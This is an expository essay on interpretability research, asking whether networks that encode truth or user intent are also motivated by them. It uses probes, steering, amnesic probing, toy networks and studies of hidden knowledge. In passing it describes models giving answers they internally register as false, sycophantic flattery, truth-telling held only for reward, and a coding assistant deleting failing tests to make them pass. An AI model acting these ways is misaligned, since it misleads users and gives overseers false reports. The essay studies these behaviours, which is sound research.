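# Representing a concept and being motivated by it in trained neural networks

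## How a trained network holds a concept

A person can know what honesty requires and not care about it. A swindler has to keep careful track of the facts, because he needs to know which ones to hide and which lies a victim could check. He may know the truth as well as anyone, but it influences what he says only as something to avoid.

A trained neural network, the kind of program behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may similarly encode a concept without that concept determining what it does. Encoding here means that an observer could read the concept off the network's internal numbers. Those numbers might separate true statements from false ones while the network writes a falsehood, or represent what a user wants while the network does something else. The distinction matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems serve the purposes people intend, because the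 remedies differ. A network that never formed a concept has to learn it, but if the network already has the concept and its outputs go against it, teaching it more of the same facts may do nothing.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which of these is the case. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) imagines a driver, Maha, who has to fetch her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If she fails, she may still have an accurate map but have run into roadworks. A map can also carry information that plays no part in anyone's driving, such as which ink the printer had in stock. Yetman therefore treats carrying information and playing a part in behaviour as separate conditions, each needing its own test. For a network, these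 tests involve reading and changing its internal numbers.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update in two steps and adds it to what is already there: an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write layer ℓ as

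h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the list after the attention step. The list of numbers at one layer, for one position in the text, is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that appears in many experiments, there are 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist all the way up, including information that no later layer does anything with.

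The survey defines a concept as a unit of information that can be recognised across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". The truth of a statement also fits this definition. A single number in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have numbers.

Researchers therefore look for directions that represent concepts. If an activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, a direction is an arrow in that space, and the point's position along the arrow measures how strongly the concept is present. A direction can combine all 4,096 coordinates, and the space has room for a great many directions at nearly right angles to one another, so they interfere only a little.

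The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues call a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Networks also hold some information in curved or scattered forms that no single direction captures. Even where a direction captures a concept well, the network may hold the same concept in other places too.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

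Researchers usually find a direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and ran each through the network. At every layer they saved the activation at the closing full stop, where attention could have collected information from the whole sentence. They then trained a probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements and kept 478 for testing.

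The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b shifts this total, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that p serves as the probability that the statement is true. A total of 2 gives 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Training starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares p with the correct label and adjusts w and b to reduce the error. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation beforehand and omit b. The trained w is an arrow in activation space, the probe's candidate for a truth direction.

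A cruder way to find a direction for truth is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. The result can differ from w. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that the fitting procedure tilts w away from any other property whose direction overlaps with that of truth. The tilt helps to sort statements, but it can make w differ from the direction along which the network's representation of truth varies.

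Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine pairs of one true and one false statement, and the true one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

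An AUC near 0 is also informative, since it means the probe ranks true and false statements almost exactly backwards. Poulis and colleagues saw this when they tested early-layer probes trained on plain city statements on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe could produce that pattern by detecting whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth in plain sentences but is the opposite of truth in negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe sorted both kinds of sentence correctly. A direction is therefore specific to a layer, and a high score on one set of sentences does not guarantee that the direction represents truth.

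A high probe score also means little if the wording of the statements gives the answer away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a floor for probe scores by predicting the label from the words alone, with no access to the network. The floor it reports is close to 0.5 on most of the standard truth datasets, so probes that score well there are picking up something the network has computed.

Researchers prefer simple probes because a large, flexible one might work out the answer itself from other information in the activation. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which a child's success shows that you could follow the clues too, but a very clever person's success doesn't. If a weighted sum of the activation's values is enough to recover the information, the network's later layers could easily use it too, but no probe can establish whether they do.

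### From activations to an answer

At the end of the stack, the network compares the last activation with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Call the list for token i u_i. The token's score, its logit, is

z_i = u_i·h

To turn the logits into probabilities, the network divides e^(z_i) for each token i by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. It then outputs the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

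When a question has two possible answers, such as TRUE and FALSE, the network's preference can be measured by the logit margin, z_TRUE − z_FALSE. Its sign shows which answer the network prefers, and its size shows how strongly. The margin equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because both have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. If the margin falls from 5 to 1, the network still prefers TRUE, but much less strongly, and a count of right and wrong answers would not change.

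One can turn the margin into a verdict on a statement. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common recipe, which is to ask the model whether the statement is correct (answer A) or incorrect (answer B) and divide the probability of A by the probability of A plus the probability of B. A line of algebra shows that this ratio is σ(z_A − z_B), or, written out,

σ((u_A − u_B)·h)

This is the probe's formula with u_A − u_B in place of w, so the probe's output and the margin can be compared for any statement. An outside observer chose w to match the labels, while the network's training set u_A − u_B. If the direction that carries truth in the last activation is at right angles to u_A − u_B, a probe can classify every statement correctly even though the statement's truth has no effect on the margin. In practice, more than one step separates the probed activation from the output. *How Context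 Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes do best in the middle layers, and the many layers after them may pass the information on, change its form or outweigh it with something else.

### Changing the activations: steering and patching

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers push on it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation while the network runs:

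h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the altered activation. The arrow v can be the weights of a probe or the difference between two averages.

Marks and Tegmark added vectors to the activations of LLaMA-2 models while the models labeled claims about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. They scaled each vector so that adding it once would move the average false statement to where the probe places the average true one. On their scale, 0 means that the addition changed nothing and 1 means that the model called false claims TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe's weights scored 0.13 and the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.77, although the two classified the claims about equally well. Evidently,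 a vector that is good for detecting a concept can have only a weak effect on the model's answers when added.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, and it doesn't require a direction. Marks and Tegmark used a prompt whose last claim is that the city of Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:" for the model to complete. A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true. They ran the Toronto prompt and saved every activation. Then they ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time swapping in one saved activation at one layer and one position, and recorded the logit margin between TRUE and FALSE. If a swap moves the margin towards TRUE, the activation at that layer and position contributes to the answer. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the activations that contributed were at the city's name, at the end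 of the statement and at the final position, where the model forms its answer.

Because the copied activation comes from a real run, the experimenter doesn't have to choose how strong to make the intervention. But the copy also carries everything else the activation encodes. Swapping only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction narrows the test. An effect then shows that the network uses what the probe found and doesn't merely encode it, but not that the network is motivated by it.

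### Where concepts and behaviour come from in training

Most of a language model's concepts come from pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and each error slightly adjusts its weights. Human text contains facts, mistakes, lies and flattery, and a network that can tell these apart predicts the text better. But pretraining teaches the network to predict likely text, which is not always true. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rated France the most probable country after the words "The city of Paris is not in".

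The stages after pretraining train the network's behaviour. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good answers. Preference training then rewards the answers that people, or models trained to predict their ratings, rate higher, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of outputs that score well on some measure, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards depend on the output, so a false answer gets the same reward as a true one if the rater likes both equally, whatever the network's activations represented. A network can therefore learn a concept through prediction and later be rewarded for behaviour that conflicts with it, which is why it could represent the concept without acting on it.

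Some direct evidence supports this picture. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after the later stages of training and found the truth direction nearly unchanged, while the direction that governs refusing harmful requests had shifted. The effects of pretraining and later training are not cleanly separated, though. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, through the training of several open models. Much of it can already be present during pretraining, although the questions that elicit it most strongly become settled only later.

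### Why truth and user intent

Truth and user intent are the best test cases for studying whether a network represents a concept and is motivated by it, partly because researchers can get the labels they need for probes and a standard for judging outputs without relying on the network. They can check an atlas to see whether Chicago is in Canada. They can ask a user whether the result was what they wanted, or set a task with a plain purpose and see whether the network's actions fit it. Kindness or fairness would be much harder to test because people disagree about the labels.

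In these experiments, Marks and Tegmark consider only the truth of simple factual statements. They leave out, for instance, cases where a model obeys an instruction to answer incorrectly. They also concede that they cannot use such statements to distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe.

The other reason is that both concepts are candidates for an alignment target, the thing an AI system is meant to serve. Du and colleagues list truthfulness and instruction-following among the purposes of post-training. A user's intent goes beyond the instruction to include what the user meant but did not spell out. Someone who asks a coding assistant to make the failing tests pass wants a program that works, and would not want the assistant to delete the tests.

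## Encoding a concept, using it and being motivated by it

A coding assistant that deletes a user's failing tests may have no internal representation of what the user wanted. It may also have one that doesn't affect its later layers, or one that does affect them but has less influence on its behavior than something else, such as a report in which every test passes. To separate these cases, it helps to distinguish three grades in which a network can hold a concept: encoding it, using it and being motivated by it.

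A network encodes a concept if an observer could read the concept off its activations. It uses the concept if removing or changing the concept changes what the network does. The concept is motivating if the network's choices serve it, even when it no longer coincides with the things that usually go with it. A motivating concept has to be used, and a used concept has to be encoded somewhere, though perhaps in a form that a linear probe would miss. But a network can encode a concept without using it, or use it without being motivated by it.

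### Encoded: a probe can read it

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives exact tests for encoding and use. Let h(s) be the activation that an input s produces at some layer, and let Z be a property, such as whether a statement is true. Her information criterion holds if a probe can be trained to predict Z from h(s) with low enough error on held-out inputs.

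The probe's error puts a number on how much the activation reveals. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) for the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. The information that h carries about Z is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected cross-entropy error can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus that error is a lower bound on the information the activation h carries about Z. If half the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about truth. A high error doesn't show that the activation carries little information, because a better probe might exist.

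A probe can also score well by memorising. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, describes a comparison by Voita and Titov in which probes at one layer reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on a real linguistic task and 91.9 per cent on a control task, where each word had a random label. The tasks differed far more in codelength, a measure that also includes the effort of fitting the probe. The codelength was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones.

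### Used: removing it changes the output

Harding's use criterion requires an intervention. The experimenter reduces the information about Z in the activation, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the remaining layers. If the network then does worse at the task, in the way one would expect from losing Z, it was using Z.

Removing information from a network is evidence that the network used it only if the output changes in the expected way. In one of her examples, a network has to supply the verb after "the man with the children", and it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular and the network then splits its probability evenly between the two verbs, that is evidence that it used the information. If it instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the prediction may be worse,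 but the network still distinguishes singular from plural, so the intervention must have damaged something else.

Real experiments only approximate this. Nobody knows in what form the later layers pick up Z, so the experimenter has to make it undetectable to every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The experimenter should also preserve the other properties encoded in the same numbers. If the intervention has no effect, the result is still inconclusive because, as Harding points out, later layers may contain back-up mechanisms that compensate for the loss.

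### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran a test of this kind on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, when it predicts words. For each property they took these steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's last-layer activations.
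2. Delete what the probe relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (w·h)w, which leaves nothing along w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions too, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy again.

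Deleting any directions might lower accuracy, so the researchers also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. In another check, they gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained the layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

The table gives the results in per cent. BERT's accuracy starts so high because its input included the word it had to predict.

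| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

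A probe could tell where phrases start with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Yet deleting that information did not reduce BERT's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task (p = 0.871). Six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a property can be easy to read and make no difference to the output.

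Phrase boundaries make no difference, at least at that layer. But when the experimenters hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did. Deletions had a larger effect in the middle layers than elsewhere. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only carry them along afterwards.

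The large drops at the top of the table are harder to interpret. To remove grammatical relations, INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the procedure for three of the properties and found that for two of them random deletion did more damage than INLP. They then tried a method that deletes fewer directions, one per label. Each direction is the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. Removing fine part of speech this way lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 65.4 per cent, while deleting 45 random directions lowered it by less than one point. This makes the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech better than it was in 2020.

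Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable, so that result still depends on INLP. Deleting too much should exaggerate any damage, but the test found none. However, INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, so the model may still have used information about phrase boundaries that INLP missed.

### Three toy networks

Deleting a property from a network's representations shows whether the output depends on that property, but not in which direction. The direction hardly matters for part of speech, but it does for truth, because a network could use its representation of truth to produce false answers.

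Suppose three networks each have to say whether a statement is true. Each holds two numbers, t and u. The number t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The number u is +1 if the user would like to hear "yes" and −1 if the user would like to hear "no". Each network answers "yes" if its score is positive and "no" otherwise. Network A's score is t + 3u, network B's is −t, and network C's is 3t + u.

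| Statement | User wants | A: t + 3u | B: −t | C: 3t + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | 4, yes | −1, no | 4, yes |
| true | no | −2, no | −1, no | 2, yes |
| false | yes | 2, yes | 1, yes | −2, no |
| false | no | −4, no | 1, yes | −4, no |

The two middle rows are conflict cases, in which the answer based on truth differs from the answer based on approval. A probe would decode t perfectly in all three networks.

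Network A gives the answer the user wants in every row. Deleting t leaves a score of 3u, which always has the same sign as before, so no answer changes. The score does change by 1, which would show in the logit margin. Steering could mislead here, because if the user wants a yes and someone pushes t down to −4, the score becomes −1 and A answers no, although t at its normal size never decides the answer. A strong enough push shows what the network could respond to, which may be more than it depends on in normal use.

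Network B is wrong every time. With t deleted, its score is always 0, so it answers no to everything and is right about half the statements. B clearly uses truth, but not to produce correct answers. Harding defines use by a loss of performance, so whether B meets her criterion depends on what its task is taken to be. If the task is to mislead, deleting t makes B worse, but if the task is to answer correctly, deleting t makes it better. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has a similar requirement, and treats it as evidence of use when a model's behaviour degrades as its internal belief becomes less accurate. B's answers would instead become more accurate. Yetman describes a similar case, in which a traveller lines up the compass rose on a map of Toronto the wrong way round and gets lost every time. The traveller is still using the map, and for that reason Yetman doesn't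 tie representation to success.

Network C gives the true answer in every row. With t deleted, its score is u, and its answers change in the two cases where truth and approval conflict but not in the other two. An experimenter who tested only statements on which truth and approval agree would conclude that C does not use truth, because approval alone produces the same answers there.

Real users care more about some answers than others, so approval can vary in strength, with u equal to +s or −s. C answers truthfully when s is 1 or 2. When s is 3, the two terms cancel in a conflict, the score is 0, and C answers no whatever the facts are. When s is 4 or more, C gives the answer the user wants in every conflict. A is built the same way but switches at a strength of one third. Being motivated by truth is therefore a matter of degree, and the switching point is more informative than classifying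 a network as motivated or not.

These networks also show that a false answer doesn't always mean a network has misrepresented the facts. Harding tests for misrepresentation by overwriting the internal state with the correct value and checking whether the output improves. If it does, the internal state was wrong. In A and B, t is already correct, so there is nothing to overwrite, and the error comes from what happens to t afterwards.

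### Motivating: conflict, context and cost

A test for motivation has to include conflict cases, because A and C give identical answers everywhere else. It also has to cover more than one kind of situation. Yetman objects that Harding's criteria tie a representation to a single task, whereas having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other. A motive should likewise help explain what a network does across different situations. A network that puts truth before approval when asked about capital cities, but approval before truth when asked about the user's business plan, has at best a narrow motive.

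Serving the concept should also require the network to give up something it otherwise favors. A network whose score is 0.1t, with no term for approval, would stick to the truth however angry the user got, so it would pass an approval test at any strength. But a slight pull from something it does respond to, such as a preference for short answers, could be enough to make it drop the truth. Before treating a network's resistance to a rival consideration as strong evidence of motivation, researchers should check that the rival affects the network's behavior when truth is not at stake.

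### The same content, believed or desired

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes the difference between encoding a concept and being motivated by it as the difference between a content and an attitude toward that content. The content is a proposition, for instance that a war has broken out. A system might believe the proposition, have it as a goal, or suppose it to work out what would follow. You can find the proposition in a network's activations without knowing which of these attitudes the system has toward it.

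Yetman's simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Both numbers are about the temperature of the room, but intervening on each one shows the difference. Raising the stored reading to 75 switches the heating off, so the room gets colder, whereas raising the target to 75 keeps the heating on until the room is warmer than before. Yetman distinguishes representations that are supposed to fit the world from those that the world is supposed to be made to fit.

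The number t in the toy networks is like the thermostat's reading. Whatever motive C has lies in what the later layers do with t, which is to multiply it by 3. B has exactly the same t but with a minus sign in front, so no probe for t could distinguish B from C, however accurate. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make the related point that representation in general depends on what downstream parts of the system do with a state as well as on what produces it.

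A trained network's motives may not appear in its activations at all. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing dispositions, which it would hold in its weights. He also notes that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals. Researchers can train a probe for truth using labels from a reference work such as an atlas, but to train a probe for a network's goals, they would need to know those goals beforehand.

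Even a unit that seems to correspond to a motive may not correspond to one. Chalmers discusses a unit that researchers extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model flatters its user. He points out that a system can flatter without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept of flattery, so the unit might reflect a habit.

### Truth for its own sake or for a reward

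A witness may tell the truth in court because she thinks people should, or because she fears a charge of perjury. As long as lying is punished, her testimony is the same either way. Philosophers would call truth a final motive in the first case and an instrumental one in the second.

A network could have the same ambiguity. Let r be the reward that the network predicts for answering yes, minus the reward it predicts for answering no. Suppose a careful grader rewards true answers, so that r always equals t. A network whose score is t and a network whose score is r then give the same answer to every question. This includes questions where the user would approve of a false answer, since the grader's reward doesn't depend on the user's approval. If the second network computes r from t, deleting t would change both networks' answers, so that test doesn't distinguish them either.

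Separating them requires reversing r while holding t fixed. One way is to give the network good evidence that the grader will reward the false answer. If it was giving true answers for the reward, it should switch to the false one. This works only if the network's expectations change, so an experimenter would want to confirm the change with a probe. The other way is to patch r directly, which requires finding it first. It would be an evaluative representation, an internal state that tracks how good an option is for the network and, when altered, changes what the network chooses.

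Either version rules out only one motive, the reward it reverses. A network that keeps giving true answers when the grader prefers false ones might do so for some other reward, and a score such as 3t + r would mix the two motives. Training history doesn't settle the question either, since a network that was rewarded for true answers need not represent reward at all.

### Whether a network can have a motive

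One may object that talk of motives has no clear sense for a network, because wanting requires a mind and it is far from agreed that language models have one. Some philosophers hold that attitudes like belief and desire require consciousness or understanding. Others regard them as crude categories even for people. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject most of the general arguments against AI minds and think language models do have internal representations of the world. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive, although the behaviour of models in games suggests plans and goals.

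The tests above are behavioural and causal, and they don't require an inner feeling. Chalmers proposes speaking of generalised attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind and which even a thermostat can have. These attitudes get their meaning from a principle that links belief and desire to action. Roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

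Under this principle, being motivated by truth means aiming at answers that match the facts. Suppose an experimenter reverses t in networks B and C, so that both now have the facts wrong. C starts giving false answers and B starts giving true ones. By the same principle, C is still the network motivated by truth, because its answers would be correct if its information were. A single false answer is therefore little evidence of a network's motive unless we know what the network had encoded at the time.

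If a thermostat has a motive in this sense, then having one requires little, and it doesn't tell us whether anything matters to the network or whether the network could be to blame. The reply also leaves open how stable a pattern has to be to count as a motive. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A model that favours truth under one wording of a question and approval under another could be said to have a weak motive, two motives or none.

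It can also remain unclear which concept motivates the network. Landau and Keren recall the philosopher Jerry Fodor's problem of whether a state that normally responds to dogs, but also responds to horses in bad light, represents dogs or represents dogs and badly lit horses. Similarly, a network that follows its "truth" direction rather than approval in every test might be following common belief, and Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't separate common belief from truth with their statements. Separating them would require statements on which common belief is wrong and the network has enough information to detect the error.

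## False answers from networks that encode the right one

Networks often give false answers even when the user has no reason to prefer them. Someone who asks which company builds a certain bus, or whether a conclusion follows from some premises, usually has no stake in the answer, so a wish for approval can't explain the error as it can explain flattery. Yet a probe can sometimes decode the right answer from the network's activations. Either the network failed to carry that answer through to its output, or the probe found information that the network never used.

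### Early claims that models know more than they say

The idea that language models encode more than they output goes back to 2022 and 2023. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell from a network's activations whether statements are true. They wanted to do this without labels, because labels may not exist for hard questions.

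Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer Yes and once with No, and saved the activation for each version. From each activation they subtracted the average for its answer word, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the word "Yes". They then trained a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that minimise

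L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 62.8 per cent for the models' own answers. Just over half of that difference arose because the models favoured one of the two answers. When Burns and colleagues moved the threshold on the logit margin so that each answer came out equally often, the models' accuracy rose to 67.2 per cent without access to activations.

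*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also tested whether wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt would mislead the models. Most were not misled, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed at about 83 per cent. This was early evidence that a model's output can get worse while the answer it encodes does not.

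Azaria and Mitchell went further in the title of their 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they fed a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and trained a small neural network to classify each statement as true or false from the model's activations. Because the researchers supplied the statements, the classifier's success shows that the model encodes whether a statement is true as it reads it. To lie, though, the model would have to produce a falsehood because it is false.

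Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at whether such mismatches resemble deception. In one of their examples, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer prefers "yes", while a probe on its activations favours "no". They compared probes with the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, and sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

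- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, and they did not claim that the models had any intention.

On two of the three datasets, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right when the probe was wrong nearly as often as the probe was right when the model was wrong. The deception pattern was common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. But the probes made many errors there, and the models' answers were right only 50 to 51 per cent of the time, so the models could have produced the pattern by strongly favouring one answer word. Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would change the CREAK results.

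The researchers concluded that most mismatches come from different prediction pathways rather than a hidden intent to mislead, partly because a suitably weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six cases. That could not happen if the model's answer were only a corrupted copy of what the probe reads. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled questions. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such questions, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets.

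### Answers a network can rank first but doesn't produce

Judging what a network knows from one answer is risky, since a different wording or another random draw might give a different result. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking instead. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and give each answer a score computed from the network. Then

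K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K resembles an AUC computed within a single question. An external score can use only the network's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. The network has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

They illustrate this with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three scores rank six answers for Google's Gemma 2 9B. P(True) is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

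| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe's average K beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, with 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. (In the bus example it would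 be 60 per cent, since 1 is 60 per cent more than 5/8.)

On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. If the sampled answers had always included the correct one, accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent.

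The probe reads activations from a run in which the candidate answer is already in the text, so it measures whether the network can recognise the answer. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. The result does not show that the answer was present while the network was writing something else, or that the model withheld it. A perfect K means only that the probe ranks the correct answer above the wrong ones. In the bus example, it does so while giving "Volvo" a probability of just 0.08.

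A general tendency to say "True" can't explain the gap, because it would raise every candidate's score and leave their order the same. The external scores ranked the answers less well, but the study tried only three such scores, and a better prompt might narrow the difference.

### A network that answers YES to everything

When a model is asked an open question, the right answer may never come up. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) avoided this problem in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer with one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion follows.

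The 600 problems covered 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each came with a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. Some invalid conclusions rearranged the same words. For instance, where a valid conclusion had the application building successfully and the module being tested, the invalid one swapped the two. The model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so it was right exactly half the time.

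A linear probe, trained on 29 structures and tested on the one left out, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for counting words shared between premises and conclusion. Some of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone, because a false conclusion can sound implausible whatever the premises are, and a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. But when the invalid conclusion merely swapped who did what, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so on those items the activations must have reflected the premises too.

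The logit margin between YES and NO, which takes no training to compute, had an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually got a higher margin than invalid ones, so most of the information had reached the output. But all 1,200 margins were positive, which means the network answered YES every time.

Four made-up margins show how this works:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 4.5 |
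|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 5.2 | YES | YES |
| valid | 4.9 | YES | YES |
| invalid | 4.1 | YES | NO |
| invalid | 3.8 | YES | NO |

Both valid items score higher than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1.0, but a threshold of 0 gives only 50 per cent accuracy. Raising the threshold to 4.5 classifies all four correctly without changing their order. Villuri and colleagues measure this error with the threshold offset, which is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. The offset in this example is 4.5/0.57, or about 7.9. In Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6.

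To correct the offset, a new threshold τ was chosen on 29 structures and applied to the remaining one, with each structure held out in turn. The best τ was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. It didn't reach 100 because the margins of valid and invalid items overlap. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and needs no labelled answers, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

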